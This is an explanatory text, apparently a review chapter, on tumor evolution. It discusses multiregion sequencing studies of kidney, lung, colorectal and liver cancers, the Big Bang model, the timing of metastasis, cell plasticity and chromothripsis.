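Parallel evolution is the best evidence for selection that a family tree can provide. If 128 mutations fell at random on 20,000 genes of equal size, the chance that at least one gene would receive three of them would be below one in a thousand, but about a third of such tumors would have a gene with two. Real genes also differ in length and mutation rate, so some collect several mutations by chance. A pair of mutations is therefore persuasive mainly in a gene that researchers already associate with the cancer, as they did with *SETD2*. Even then, the pair is evidence that losing the gene helped cells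 in that tumor, but it provides little information about whether the tumor's other branches had any advantage.

### Ten kidney tumors

Gerlinger, Horswell and colleagues (2014), in *Genomic architecture and evolution of clear cell renal cell carcinomas*, added eight tumors to the first two. On average, 67% of the protein-changing mutations in a tumor (range 28% to 92%) were missing from at least one of its regions. Of the 49 driver mutations the team identified, 36 (73%) were subclonal, as were 57 (75%) of the 76 gains and losses of chromosome segments it considered drivers.

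Inactivation of *VHL* and loss of part of chromosome 3 were on the trunk of all ten trees. Mutations in *PBRM1* were on the trunk in three of the six tumors that had them. All the other driver mutations were on branches. The researchers called a mutation a driver if it disrupted a gene already known from other tumors, or closely resembled a known cancer mutation. Such a mutation may have no effect in the cell where it arises, so the true share of drivers that are subclonal could be lower than 73%.

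Single biopsies had apparently missed many of these changes. The team compared its results with those from 102 tumors that The Cancer Genome Atlas had sampled once each.

| Mutated gene | Atlas tumors, one sample each (102) | Individual regions (79) | Tumors with the mutation in any region (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PBRM1* | 42% | 39% | 60% |
| *BAP1* | 21% | 23% | 40% |
| *SETD2* | 18% | 27% | 30% |
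| *TP53* | 5% | 6% | 40% |

The frequencies in individual regions resemble those in the atlas, which suggests that the ten tumors were not unusual. *TP53* stands out because its mutations were confined to small parts of several tumors. But 40% of ten tumors is only four patients, so the last column is a rough guide at best.

More reads from a single biopsy would not have solved the problem, because of the clonal illusion described earlier. Within individual regions, 71% of the driver mutations that were absent elsewhere in the tumor appeared to be in all of the region's cancer cells.

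Mixed regions caused the opposite confusion by making branch mutations look like trunk mutations. Six of 62 regions clearly contained more than one subclone. In one tumor, 38 mutations were present in every region, but 13 of them had low frequencies in one region because only a minority of its cells carried them. These 13 had arisen on a branch, though a table of presence and absence would have put them on the trunk. The team separated such mixtures before building the trees, but could do so only where a group of mutations had clearly lower frequencies than the rest.

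Four of the eight new tumors had parallel evolution. One had three separate mutations in *BAP1*, and another had two different activating mutations in *PIK3CA*. All three tumors with parallel *SETD2* mutations gained them on branches, while the other seven had no *SETD2* mutation. Losing *SETD2* may therefore benefit a tumor only in certain surroundings or when combined with certain earlier mutations.

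### Lung cancer in 100 and 421 patients

TRACERx, a British research program, follows patients from surgery until cure or relapse and sequences several regions of each tumor. *Tracking the evolution of non-small-cell lung cancer* (Jamal-Hanjani, Wilson and colleagues, 2017) covers the first 100 lung cancer patients, none of whom had received cancer drugs before surgery. The team sequenced 327 regions, typically three per tumor. In the median tumor, 30% of the mutations and 48% of the chromosome gains and losses were subclonal. Driver mutations in *EGFR*, *MET*, *BRAF* and *TP53* were almost always truncal, but more than 75% of the tumors also had a subclonal driver.

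Without the additional regions, 76% of the subclonal mutations could have looked clonal. Jamal-Hanjani's team took this as a sign that selection had favored subclones within individual regions. But a region can also be uniform because it grew from a few cells in one sector, as happened with neutral mutations in the simulations by Waclaw and Bozic described earlier.

Frankell, Dietzen and colleagues (2023), in *The evolution of lung cancer and impact of subclonal selection in TRACERx*, tested for selection more directly. Their cohort of 421 patients included 98 of the first 100, and they built family trees for 401 tumors. Tumors had an average of 4.2 truncal driver mutations and 2.8 subclonal ones. The researchers then calculated dN/dS, which compares protein-changing with silent mutations, separately for the trunks and the branches.

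In adenocarcinoma, the most common type in the cohort, subclonal mutations in 22 of 40 cancer genes showed significant positive selection. These genes included *TP53* and *KRAS*, which researchers usually regard as genes that start a tumor. In squamous cell carcinoma, the second most common type, this was true of 11 of 31 genes. Selection was still stronger on the trunk than on the branches for most genes.

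The team also tested whether selection explained why some subclones had taken over a whole region. For adenocarcinoma mutations found in every cancer cell of at least one region but not of the whole tumor, dN/dS in lung cancer genes was 2.09, which implies that selection accounts for about half of the protein-changing mutations. For other subclonal mutations, the ratio was 1.33, which implies about a quarter. Subclones that took over a region therefore seem more likely to carry drivers, though the ratios' 95% confidence intervals (1.29 to 3.39 and 1.00 to 1.76) overlap.

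Squamous tumors had more of these large expansions than adenocarcinomas, yet their subclonal mutations in lung cancer genes showed no significant selection when the team pooled them. Some squamous subclones may have filled their regions by chance or because of where they started. Drivers outside the measured genes, such as chromosome gains, could also be responsible. Selection is also harder to detect in a smaller number of tumors.

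These results are stronger than the dN/dS evidence from single samples, because a mutation absent from one region is less likely to be a misclassified truncal mutation. Misclassification is still possible, because some cells can lose the chromosome segment that carries a truncal mutation. In the 2017 cohort, such losses probably explained a median of 13% of the subclonal mutations per sample. If the method misses one of these losses, it will wrongly label a founding driver as late.

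### Parallel changes in chromosomes

The lung tumors had far less parallel evolution of mutations than the kidney tumors. Jamal-Hanjani's team found none in the first 100 patients, and Frankell's team found only six cases in the larger cohort among the driver genes it reports. Parallel chromosome changes were much more common.

Researchers detect gains and losses that arose separately in different regions of a tumor by using the inherited differences between the maternal and paternal copies of a chromosome. If two regions both have an extra copy of the same segment, but the extra copy is maternal in one and paternal in the other, the two gains must have happened separately. In the 2017 study, 62% of the 92 tumors with suitable data had at least one such mirrored gain or loss. In five tumors, separate subclones had each gained extra copies of a segment containing known cancer genes, such as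 *CDK4*.

Most mirrored changes are weaker evidence of selection than three mutations in *SETD2*. A chromosome segment can contain hundreds of genes, and an unstable tumor gains and loses so many segments that some of these changes will coincide by chance. Jamal-Hanjani and colleagues found that most of the parallel gains and losses of whole chromosome arms matched changes that are unusually common across lung cancers. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would a tendency of certain arms to break or be missorted when cells divide.

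The larger cohort also showed that whole-genome doubling is subclonal more often than first reported. In 2017, 76% of the tumors had doubled their genome, and the doubling appeared to be truncal in all but three. In 2023 the share was similar, at 77%, but 19% of the tumors had at least one subclonal doubling, and 10% had several on parallel branches. In 24 of the 39 tumors with parallel doublings, all regions had doubled the same number of times, so earlier methods would have placed the event on the trunk.

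Frankell and colleagues could separate these events because a doubling also copies the mutations already present. If two regions share a subclonal mutation that is on two copies of the chromosome in one region but only one copy in the other, the doubling in the first region must have come after the two lineages split from the trunk. A feature that every region shares is therefore not necessarily truncal, even when no region is mixed.

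### Heterogeneity and relapse

In the first 100 lung cancer patients, the share of subclonal chromosome changes predicted relapse, but the share of subclonal mutations did not. Patients with a share of subclonal chromosome changes above the median had 4.9 times the rate of relapse or death of those below it (confidence interval 1.8 to 13.1). In the full cohort, with about three times as long a follow-up, the ratio fell to 1.38, and the share of subclonal mutations again made no significant difference. Part of the drop in the ratio may be due to timing, because the tumors with the most varied chromosomes tended to relapse within a year of surgery, and longer follow-up adds later relapses. Small early studies also often overestimate an effect.

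The size of recent subclonal expansions was a better predictor. These expansions are subclones at the tips of the family tree, with no detectable descendants. An older subclone may be large only because one of its descendants expanded, so Frankell's team concentrated on the tips. Patients with above-median expansions had 1.7 times the rate of relapse or death, and the association persisted after the team accounted for tumor stage, age, smoking and other factors. Subclonal genome doubling, but not truncal doubling, was also associated with earlier relapse.

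These results fit the idea that a subclone still expanding at surgery is dangerous. But a fast-growing tumor may both produce large young subclones and spread early, without the subclones causing the relapse. The number of subclonal mutations predicted nothing in either analysis, as one would expect if most are passengers.

### When metastases left the primary tumor

If a metastasis lacks some of the truncal mutations, which every cancer cell in the primary tumor carries, its founder must have split from the common lineage before those mutations spread through the tumor. Researchers call this early divergence. A metastasis that carries all the truncal mutations diverged late, after the last of them had spread.

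*The evolution of non-small cell lung cancer metastases in TRACERx*, published in 2023, applied this test to 126 patients whose cancer had spread. About 75% of the metastases had diverged late. In the 32 cases with early divergence, simulations suggested that the metastatic clone had probably arisen before the tumor was 8 mm wide, the smallest size at which doctors usually investigate a lung spot further. Drivers could still arise after the split. *Molecular Residual Disease in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that 42 of the 126 cases had driver mutations found only in the metastasis.

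The estimated timing of divergence depends on how thoroughly researchers have sampled the primary tumor. If a mutation is in all three sampled regions but absent from a fourth, unsequenced region, a metastasis from the fourth will lack the mutation and seem to have diverged early, even if it left the tumor shortly before surgery. The 2023 study suggests that undersampling may partly explain why research on breast and colorectal cancer has mostly found early divergence. Undersampling could also have inflated the number of early cases in the lung study itself.

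Sampling metastases more fully also reveals more complex patterns of spread. *Predicting the next move* (Lorenz, Hillmer and Brägelmann, 2023) reports that the 2023 data pointed mostly to metastases seeded by a single clone. *Evolutionary characterization of lung cancer metastasis* (Hessey, Bunkum and colleagues, 2026) examined 501 samples from 24 patients, some of them from PEACE, a British program that collects tissue after death. In 62.5% of the patients, more than one subclone of the primary tumor had spread. Over half of the sampled metastases came from other metastases rather than directly from the lung, and some lineages doubled their genomes after spreading. With about 21 samples per patient, the team could detect routes of spread that one or two samples would have missed. Patients sampled this extensively probably had advanced disease, so the proportions may not apply to people who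 relapse at a single site.

### Seven kinds of kidney tumor

The program's kidney study, TRACERx Renal, let researchers look for patterns across many tumors' family trees. In *Deterministic Evolutionary Trajectories Influence Primary Tumor Growth*, Turajlic, Xu and colleagues (2018) studied 1,206 regions from 101 patients, with a median of seven regions per tumor and a maximum of 75. They sequenced about 110 suspected kidney cancer genes very deeply instead of the whole exome, so their trees contain mainly drivers and few of the passengers that would help date the branches.

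The tumors had up to 30 driver events each. Inactivation of *VHL* was almost always truncal, as in the earlier studies, and most of the variety arose later. Five patients had two separate kidney tumors. In every pair, the tumors had evolved independently, yet both had a damaged *VHL* pathway. This suggests that losing the pathway is nearly required for this cancer to start.

Of the untreated tumors, 13% had parallel evolution, including one with ten different *SETD2* mutations. Sampling more regions gives researchers more chances to find a second mutation in any gene, so the team used a statistical test that accounted for the number of regions and how often each gene was mutated overall. *SETD2*, *BAP1* and *PTEN* still had more parallel mutations than expected by chance. Another tumor had five *BAP1* and three *SETD2* mutations, but no clone had mutations in both genes, which may mean that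 a cell gains little from losing both. The same tendency appeared across the cohort but was not statistically significant.

The researchers sorted the tumors into seven evolutionary subtypes by which drivers occurred and in what order. Three subtypes combine a *PBRM1* mutation with another change, one each with *SETD2* mutations, mTOR pathway changes, and chromosome gains and losses. *BAP1* mutations define a fourth subtype, a fifth has an intact *VHL* gene, and a sixth has few known drivers beyond the founding ones. The seventh consists of the fast-spreading tumors mentioned earlier, which have several drivers on the trunk. At the other extreme, slower-spreading tumors were highly branched, with more than ten subclonal drivers.

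Each of the seven groups contains at most about 15 tumors on average, so the boundaries between them are uncertain. A later analysis of the cohort, *Tracking Nongenetic Evolution from Primary to Metastatic ccRCC* (2025), did find that the subtypes had different surroundings, with few immune cells in tumors with intact *VHL* and more in *BAP1* tumors. The immune system may favor certain mutations, or the mutations may attract or repel immune cells. Samples taken at a single time can't show which came first.

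### Branches without selection

Any tumor whose cells do not mix will look branched if researchers sample it in enough places. Suppose each division adds one mutation to the exome, and all the cells in one region descend from a single cell 25 divisions after the tumor's founder. Every cell in that region will carry the same 25 mutations that the founder lacked, even if none of these mutations affects growth. A second region on the other side of the tumor will have a different set. The table would look much like the invented one above, with a trunk, two branches and a clonal illusion in each region.

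How a tumor grows also affects how branched it becomes. *Spatial patterns of tumour growth impact clonal diversification* (2021) combined simulations with the TRACERx Renal data and linked growth at the surface to highly branched trees and slow progression. In the simulations, diversity rose and later collapsed. The number of clones in the real tumors similarly rose with size up to about 10 cm and then leveled off. In a highly branched kidney tumor, the growth pattern may therefore cause both the branching and the slow progression.

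Sampling more regions would make the trees more complete, but it is hard to know how many are enough. In seven of the ten kidney tumors from 2014, each additional region kept adding mutations. If a subclone occupies a tenth of a tumor, three randomly placed samples will all miss it 73% of the time, and seven will all miss it 48% of the time. Comparisons of heterogeneity between tumors are therefore fair only if they account for the number of regions sampled.

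Each region is also a large population of cells. The TRACERx lung laboratory cut pieces of 20 to 30 milligrams, which contain 20 to 30 million cells at a billion cells per gram. It generally counted a mutation only if it appeared in at least 2% of the reads in one region. A single piece could therefore contain an undetected lineage of half a million cells.

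## Gland by gland: the Big Bang model of colorectal cancer

Researchers can sample much smaller lineages from colorectal tumors than from the pieces of tissue used in most multiregion studies. The lining of a healthy bowel contains millions of tiny tubes, and a few stem cells at the base of each one replace its other cells. Most colorectal tumors keep a version of this structure and grow as a mass of glands. A researcher can separate one gland from its neighbors under a microscope and then extract its DNA.

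A tumor gland has fewer than about 10,000 cells, all descended from a small number of stem cells. With so few stem cells, drift soon eliminates all but one of their lineages, so the cells of a gland share a recent ancestor. A mutation that this ancestor carried on one of two chromosome copies has a variant allele frequency of about 0.5 in the gland. If only one gland in a thousand carries it, its frequency in a large mixed sample would be 0.0005, too low for ordinary sequencing to detect.

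### 349 glands from 15 tumors

In 2015 Andrea Sottoriva, Christina Curtis and colleagues used this approach on 11 colorectal carcinomas and four adenomas, their benign precursors. They took samples from opposite sides of each tumor and analyzed 349 single glands, an average of 23 per tumor. They measured chromosome gains and losses, mutations and randomly changing methylation tags, and used fluorescent probes to examine the chromosomes of individual cells.

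The glands varied to a similar degree throughout each tumor. The team found no sign that a fitter subclone had recently spread through part of a tumor, which should have left the glands there nearly identical. In the carcinomas, some subclonal mutations appeared in glands on both sides of the tumor, but not in every gland on either side. The adenomas did not show this mixing.

The researchers proposed the Big Bang model to explain these findings. In this model, the cell that founds the cancer already has the drivers it needs, and its descendants grow in a single expansion. Many subclones arise almost at once and keep roughly the same share of the tumor from then on. Selection may continue, but it is too weak to change the proportions much before the tumor is diagnosed.

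The team tested this idea by fitting a simulation of a growing tumor to the gland data, much as Williams's team later did with single samples. *Catch my drift?*, which Sottoriva co-wrote, notes that this kind of fitting typically takes millions to billions of simulation runs. It reports that a stepwise accumulation of drivers could not explain the gland data, whereas weak selection could. However, the method compares only summaries of the data, so a different kind of model that produces similar summaries could fit equally well.

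### From a mutation's location to its age

The Big Bang model relies heavily on mutations found on both sides of a tumor but not in every gland. Cells in a solid tumor usually stay near their relatives, so a subclone that starts late should form one patch. But if a subclone starts when the tumor is tiny, its cells can easily end up on opposite sides, and later growth carries them centimeters apart. *Catch my drift?* describes simulations in which dividing cells scattered a young subclone by pushing one another, without active migration.

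As the earlier takeover calculation showed, a late driver has little time to change a tumor's composition. Suppose a driver arises in one gland of a tumor that has 1,000 glands and will grow to 100,000. With no advantage, its lineage would grow 100-fold, like the rest of the tumor, and make up 0.1% of the final glands. If its growth rate were 50% higher, the lineage would grow 1,000-fold and make up about 1%. A neutral mutation that arose in one gland when the tumor had ten would end up in about 10%. The frequency of a mutation therefore depends more on its age than on its effect on fitness, unless that effect is very large.

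The study could have missed small subclones. A random sample of 23 glands has a 79% chance of missing a subclone that makes up 1% of the glands, and a 31% chance of missing one that makes up 5%. The data are evidence against large, recent sweeps, but they do not rule out late driver subclones.

Two other processes could put the same mutation on both sides of a tumor. A fitter subclone might spread across the tumor, but its glands would then share a recent ancestor and differ little from one another. The mutation might also arise twice. This is very unlikely for a change to one particular DNA letter, but more plausible for the gain of a whole chromosome, since there are only about two dozen kinds of chromosome and unstable tumors gain them often. Shared point mutations are therefore better evidence of early scattering than shared chromosome gains.

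### "Born to be bad"

Sottoriva's team thought the mixing in carcinomas came from abnormal cell movement, which a tumor also needs for invasion. Since the mixing must have happened while the tumor was tiny, they suggested that some tumors are "born to be bad", meaning that their potential for malignancy is present from the start of the expansion.

The comparison is weak evidence for this claim because it included only four adenomas. Doctors had also removed them, so nobody knows whether any would have become cancerous.

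The word "born" can also mislead, because the founder of a carcinoma's final expansion may be a cell in an adenoma that has been growing for years. *Advances in Colorectal Cancer Cell Biology and Clonal Evolution*, a January 2026 review, states that about 70% of colorectal cancers begin as adenomatous polyps. Several sweeps could have been completed in the adenoma, and they would be hard to recognize afterward.

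An early set of drivers does not guarantee malignancy either. *Subclonal diversity arises early even in small colorectal tumours* reports that even small benign polyps can have several disease-causing mutations. It also cites an experiment in which researchers switched on mutations in the cancer genes *Apc*, *Kras* and *Pik3ca* in mice at the same time. The tumors still passed through a benign stage before becoming cancerous, so something besides these mutations must have changed.

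### Signs of selection in some of the same tumors

Sun, Hu and colleagues, including Sottoriva and Curtis, reexamined some of the 2015 tumors in *Between-Region Genetic Divergence Reflects the Mode and Tempo of Tumor Evolution* (2017). They first simulated tumors without selection and tumors in which new drivers had an advantage of 1% to 10%. They then took virtual samples from two, four or eight regions.

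When fitter subclones had an advantage of at least 2%, they expanded in different parts of the tumor without taking over all of it, so each region had its own set of common mutations. Among subclonal mutations with a frequency above 0.08, the share above 0.2 rose with selection, which made it a useful measure.

In every type of simulation, more than 70% of the subclonal mutations occurred in only one region. Mutations confined to one region are therefore not evidence of selection unless they are unusually common there. Adding a second region helped more than sequencing a single region more deeply. The researchers still could not tell a 1% advantage from neutral evolution, and they grouped the two as "effectively neutral". They also could not distinguish among advantages of 2% or more.

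Sun and colleagues compared two samples from each of seven real tumors, taken more than 3 cm apart in the carcinomas. Three carcinomas resembled the effectively neutral simulations, but three others and an adenoma resembled those with selection. Seven tumors are too few to estimate how common each pattern is, but the result suggests that the Big Bang model does not describe all of the tumors that inspired it.

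The team also grew tumors from single cells of colorectal cancer cell lines in opposite flanks of mice with weakened immune systems. These tumors had no excess of common, region-specific mutations. A fully cancerous cell can therefore produce a tumor without further strong selection. But cell lines have already adapted to growth in the laboratory, and the mice lacked much of the immune pressure that might favor some subclones in a patient.

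In one of the apparently neutral carcinomas, mutations found in the bulk sample from only one side of the tumor also appeared only in single glands from that side. A few other subclonal mutations appeared in glands from both sides, either because their lineages had mixed early or because the samples straddled a boundary between subclones. Mixing seems to have been limited to a small number of early mutations.

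Mutations with similar low frequencies in the bulk sample appeared in different combinations of glands, so they belonged to separate lineages. A program that clusters mutations by frequency in a single sample could have combined them into one subclone.

### More variety in adenomas than in carcinomas

If the stepwise model of Fearon and Vogelstein is right, carcinomas should have more drivers than adenomas. *The evolutionary landscape of colorectal tumorigenesis* (Cross, Kovac and colleagues, 2018) tested this by sequencing 118 regions from nine adenomas and 15 carcinomas. Five of the carcinomas had faulty DNA repair, which produces extra mutations, so the main comparison used the other ten.

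The median adenoma had five likely drivers and the median carcinoma had six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Data from another 55 adenomas and 481 carcinomas also showed no significant difference. However, the carcinomas had more damage to *TP53* and about three times as many chromosome gains and losses. The number of mutated cancer genes therefore does not determine when an adenoma becomes malignant.

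The adenomas were more varied. In the median adenoma, 56% of mutations were missing from at least one sampled region, compared with 45% in the median carcinoma. Adenomas also had clear drivers on separate branches, including one adenoma with a *KRAS* mutation in one region and a *TP53* mutation in three others. In the ten carcinomas, Cross and colleagues found only one subclonal mutation that they were confident was harmful. *Malignant transformation and genetic alterations are uncoupled in early colorectal cancer progression* also found driver mutations that differed between regions of adenomas, independently of the adjacent carcinoma.

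Cross and colleagues then compared protein-changing mutations with silent ones. In the carcinomas, but not the adenomas, protein-changing mutations were relatively less common on the branches than on the trunks. The team concluded that selection for new drivers was weak or absent in established carcinomas but might still be acting in adenomas. They also suggested that selection in carcinomas might remove cells that changed too much. Yet the adenoma branches that carried drivers had not grown noticeably more than the others, so any advantage from the drivers was probably modest.

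These results fit the Big Bang model if it applies only after a carcinoma has begun. A recent sweep would also explain why the carcinomas were less varied than the adenomas, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. The two explanations are compatible, because one cell's descendants could take over an adenoma and then diversify neutrally. *Colorectal Cancer*, a 2018 review, describes a similar history in nine colorectal cancers studied by Uchi and colleagues. All the cells shared mutations in *APC* and *KRAS*, and later branching appeared to be neutral.

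A lineage could found the carcinoma by escaping the immune system, so selection at this transition need not act on familiar cancer genes. In *Niche engineering drives early passage through an immune bottleneck*, Gatenbee, Baker and colleagues modeled tumors and the immune system together. Their model predicted a shift from adenomas rich in T cells, which can kill tumor cells, to carcinomas with few T cells and many cells that suppress immunity. They compared adenomas and carcinomas from a cross-sectional group of patients, so their evidence about the order of events in any one tumor is indirect.

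Cross and colleagues found less mixing than the 2015 study had suggested. The farther apart two samples were in a carcinoma, the more they differed genetically, and only 10% of the samples clearly contained more than one subclone. Their sequencing could have been too shallow to detect small intermixed lineages, but their results make it unlikely that large subclones mix freely in most colorectal cancers.

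### A liver tumor sampled almost 300 times

Also in 2015, Shaoping Ling, Chung-I Wu and colleagues looked for neutral evolution in a single liver tumor. They sequenced the exomes of 23 samples, which contained 20 distinct clones, and found 35 mutations that varied between samples. They then tested 286 samples for these mutations. The clone sizes matched a model without selection, which the researchers used to estimate that the whole tumor had more than 100 million mutations in its protein-coding DNA.

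Nobody observed most of those mutations, which would each be in only a few cells. A tumor evolving under selection could also gain that many. Suppose that one division in 20 adds a coding mutation and that half of all divisions leave two surviving lineages. By the formula for neutral growth given earlier, a clone that grows from one cell to a billion will gain about 100 million coding mutations. A fitter subclone that replaced the rest of the tumor and grew to the same size would gain about as many.

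The match in clone sizes is better evidence, but 35 mutations are not enough to exclude weak selection or small driver subclones. The tumor may also be unusual. *The spatial organization of intra-tumour heterogeneity and evolutionary trajectories of metastases* compared nine liver cancers and found family trees of many shapes. The trees for patients 1, 4 and 6 were star-shaped, with many long branches from nearly the same point, which suggests rapid expansion. The other trees do not prove selection, but they show that one liver tumor cannot represent the others.

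### When colorectal cancers spread

If a carcinoma's founding cell already has most of what it needs to be malignant, its descendants might spread long before a doctor can find the tumor. *Unravelling the Complexity of Colorectal Cancer* lists early spread among the features of the Big Bang model. In 2019, Zheng Hu, Christina Curtis and colleagues tested this idea with 118 samples from 23 patients whose colorectal cancer had spread to the liver or brain.

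The later a cell leaves the primary tumor, the more mutations it carries. Suppose no cells die and each division adds one mutation to the exome. A cell that leaves after 20 doublings, when the tumor has about a million cells, carries about 20 mutations that the tumor's founder lacked. A cell that leaves after 30 doublings carries about 30. All the cells in the resulting metastasis share these mutations.

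Hu and Curtis's team found few differences between the primary tumors and their metastases, and the main drivers were usually present in both. The researchers fitted a spatial growth model to the data and estimated that the metastasis had begun early in 17 of the 21 patients they could evaluate, typically when the primary tumor was smaller than 0.01 cubic centimeters. A ball of that volume is less than 3 mm wide and contains about 10 million cells.

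Growth rates make early spread plausible. If a metastasis doubles every 60 days, it takes about five years to grow from one cell to a billion, so one that is already visible when doctors find the primary tumor must have started years before. For the same reason, patients with visible metastases are more likely than others to have had early spread, so the figure of 17 out of 21 does not apply to colorectal cancer in general.

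Other estimates suggest that the cancer spreads much later. *Genetic Alterations of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* cites a calculation that an adenoma takes about 17 years to become an advanced cancer, which then takes 1.8 years to produce metastases. This estimate and the one from Hu and Curtis's team both depend on converting mutations into time. In the example above, if the mutation rate were a third lower, the cell that left after 30 doublings would carry 20 mutations and seem to have left after 20 doublings. *Elements and evolutionary determinants of genomic divergence* adds that the apparent difference between a primary tumor and its metastasis also depends on which mutations sequencing can detect, and that researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions about timing from such differences.

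Early spread probably isn't universal, and it was the less common pattern in the lung cancers described earlier. *Research progress of colorectal cancer in genomic and transcriptomic at multi-level* (Wen, Han and Cui, 2025) describes a study of metastases in several organs. Some of these metastases came from late clones that had gained extra drivers in the bowel tumor.

### Cells that change state without mutating

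All these studies infer fitness from DNA, but cells with the same mutations can behave differently. In their 2026 review, Hu and colleagues describe plasticity as a cell's ability to change its state reversibly in response to its surroundings or to treatment. For example, a cancer cell might stop dividing when oxygen runs short and start again when a blood vessel grows nearby.

In two 2022 papers, Timon Heide, Jacob Househam and their colleagues studied this in more than 1,300 samples, mostly single glands, from 30 colorectal cancers and eight adenomas. They sequenced the DNA of many samples and measured gene activity in some. They also measured how tightly the cells packed different stretches of DNA, because this affects which genes a cell can use.

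Househam and colleagues tested whether closely related glands had similar gene activity, as they should if cells inherit it. Most of the variation in gene activity within a tumor did not follow the glands' family tree. When the team compared the trees with simulations of growing tumors, they found no evidence of subclonal selection in a considerable share of the cancers. Only some of the suspected subclonal drivers were associated with larger subclones. These results support the Big Bang model for many colorectal cancers but confirm that it has exceptions.

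Plasticity can also make evolution look neutral even when cells differ greatly in how fast they are growing at any given moment. If half the cells in every lineage divide quickly and half slowly, and each cell switches between the two states every few days, all the lineages will grow at about the same average rate over several months. Their mutation frequencies will therefore follow the neutral pattern.

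Some changes of state last longer. Heide and colleagues found changes in DNA packaging that cells passed on to their descendants, including some near unmutated cancer genes. Like the memory of inflammation in colon stem cells described earlier, such a change could enlarge a subclone that has no new driver mutation, and researchers might wrongly attribute its size to luck. Sud and Houlston cite chronic lymphocytic leukemia as a cancer whose cells differ in fitness independently of their mutations.

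Measurements of gene activity or proteins can be affected by normal cells in a tumor sample. Wen and colleagues describe a study of 146 colorectal cancer patients, 70 of them with metastases, in which metastases closely resembled the primary tumors in their genes but not in their proteins. The cancer cells may have adapted to the liver without new mutations, but normal cells in the samples could also have contributed to the difference. Wen and colleagues also cite a pattern of gene activity linked to poor survival. It disappeared when researchers grew the tumors in mice without the patients' connective-tissue cells, because it had come from those cells rather than from the cancer.

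### Where the Big Bang model applies

The model best describes how colorectal cancers without obvious regional expansions grow between the founding of the carcinoma and its diagnosis. It does not describe adenomas well, where different regions can carry different drivers, or carcinomas like the three in which Sun and colleagues found signs of selection. Researchers would need to test it separately in other organs, because growth patterns vary and few tumors have glands that are so easy to sample.

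Even where the model holds, subclones are equally fit only in their current surroundings. *Catch my drift?* points out that a mutation with no effect can become useful when conditions change, and that neutral growth preserves a lot of variety because no selective sweep removes it. If a particular drug-resistance mutation arises once in every 100 million divisions, a tumor that has gone through a billion divisions before treatment will already have acquired it about ten times.

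## Single cells and broken chromosomes: evidence for sudden change

The Big Bang model does not specify how a carcinoma's founding cell acquires its drivers. The cell's ancestors could have accumulated them one at a time over decades, or a single faulty division could have produced several at once. Broken chromosomes provide the best evidence for sudden change, because researchers can often tell from the arrangement of the pieces whether the breaks happened at the same time.

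### How a chromosome shatters

Chromothripsis, the shattering and haphazard repair of a chromosome, can begin when a cell divides. Protein fibers normally pull one copy of each chromosome to each end of the cell, but sometimes a chromosome lags behind. A membrane then forms around it separately, creating a tiny extra nucleus called a micronucleus. This membrane often ruptures, and the cell copies the DNA inside poorly, so the chromosome can break into dozens or hundreds of pieces. After a later division, the pieces may end up in a main nucleus, where repair enzymes join them in more or less random order and direction. The cell loses any pieces they fail to join.

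In 2015 Cheng-Zhong Zhang, David Pellman and colleagues reproduced the process in the laboratory. They filmed cells with micronuclei until the cells divided, then sequenced the DNA of the individual daughter cells. The new rearrangements mostly affected the chromosome that had been in the micronucleus.

Cortés-Ciriano, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehensive analysis of chromothripsis in 2,658 human cancers using whole-genome sequencing*, describe two other possible causes. Two chromosomes can fuse end to end, form a bridge when the dividing cell pulls them in opposite directions, and break. DNA copying errors can produce a similar pattern if the copying enzyme repeatedly jumps from one stretch of DNA to another. A shattered-looking chromosome in a tumor therefore does not prove that the cell once had a micronucleus.

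### Signs of a single event

Suppose that a chromosome consists of segments 1 to 8 and that one of a cell's two copies shatters. Repair enzymes join segments 5, 2, 8 and 1, some of them backward, and the cell loses segments 3, 4, 6 and 7. The other copy is still intact, so the cell now has 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 copies of segments 1 to 8, respectively. The copy number alternates between two values, however many pieces there were.

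In *Massive Genomic Rearrangement Acquired in a Single Catastrophic Event during Cancer Development*, Stephens, Greenman and colleagues (2011) reported this pattern in a 62-year-old woman with chronic lymphocytic leukemia. Her leukemia cells had 42 rearrangements involving the long arm of chromosome 4, and the copy number there alternated between one and two. The team coined the term chromothripsis and gave three reasons to think that most of the rearrangements in such cases happen together.

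The first piece of evidence was the small number of copy-number levels. If rearrangements accumulated one by one, overlapping duplications would create segments with three, four or more copies. The team tested this with SNU-C1, a colorectal cancer cell line that has 239 rearrangements on chromosome 15. In 1,000 simulations, they applied these rearrangements to a normal chromosome in random order. The number of levels rose as rearrangements accumulated and ended far higher than in the real cells.

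The second reason came from small inherited differences between the maternal and paternal copies of a chromosome. Once a deletion removes a stretch of one copy, later rearrangements generally can't restore it. One location on chromosome 15 in SNU-C1 lay within the span of 21 apparent deletions, yet the cells still had both inherited versions of it. More than 20 separate segments had kept both versions. In a gradual history, each of these segments would have had to move or duplicate before a deletion reached it. If the chromosome shattered once, they are the pieces that the cell rejoined. This argument is more convincing than the simulations, which did not include selection. Selection might favor cells with balanced copy numbers, but it can't restore a version that a lineage has lost.

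The third reason was that the breaks were close together. In the leukemia, seven rearrangements involved a single stretch of 30,000 DNA letters. This is weaker evidence, because a fragile stretch of DNA might break repeatedly over many years.

The pattern could also have been a mixture of different rearrangements from different subclones. To check, Stephens and colleagues attached fluorescent probes to five widely separated parts of chromosome 5 in a kidney cancer cell line. Every cell they examined had four normal copies of the chromosome and two copies of the same rearranged version, in which the five parts lay close together. The cells had therefore inherited the rearranged chromosome from a common ancestor and duplicated it later.

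### From 2% to 29% of tumors

Stephens and colleagues found chromothripsis in 18 of 746 cancer cell lines (2.4%) and in five of 20 bone cancers. Nine years later, Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues found clear cases in 29% of 2,543 tumors, or 40% if they included less certain ones. The frequency varied by cancer type, from none of 78 pilocytic astrocytomas, a type of brain tumor, to all of the liposarcomas, which are cancers of fat tissue. It was only 1.2% in chronic lymphocytic leukemia, where Stephens and colleagues first noticed the pattern.

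Most of the increase seems to come from better detection. The estimate from cell lines relied on arrays, which measure copy number at fixed positions in the genome but, unlike whole-genome sequencing, cannot detect which pieces are joined together. Cortés-Ciriano and colleagues also counted events that involved several chromosomes or that later damage had partly obscured. They compared methods on 109 prostate cancers in which an earlier study had found chromothripsis in 21%. Using the earlier study's program with a more complete list of rearrangements, they found it in 45%, and using their own program, they found it in 55%. In these tumors, better detection of rearrangements therefore accounts for about 70% of the increase and the new program for the rest.

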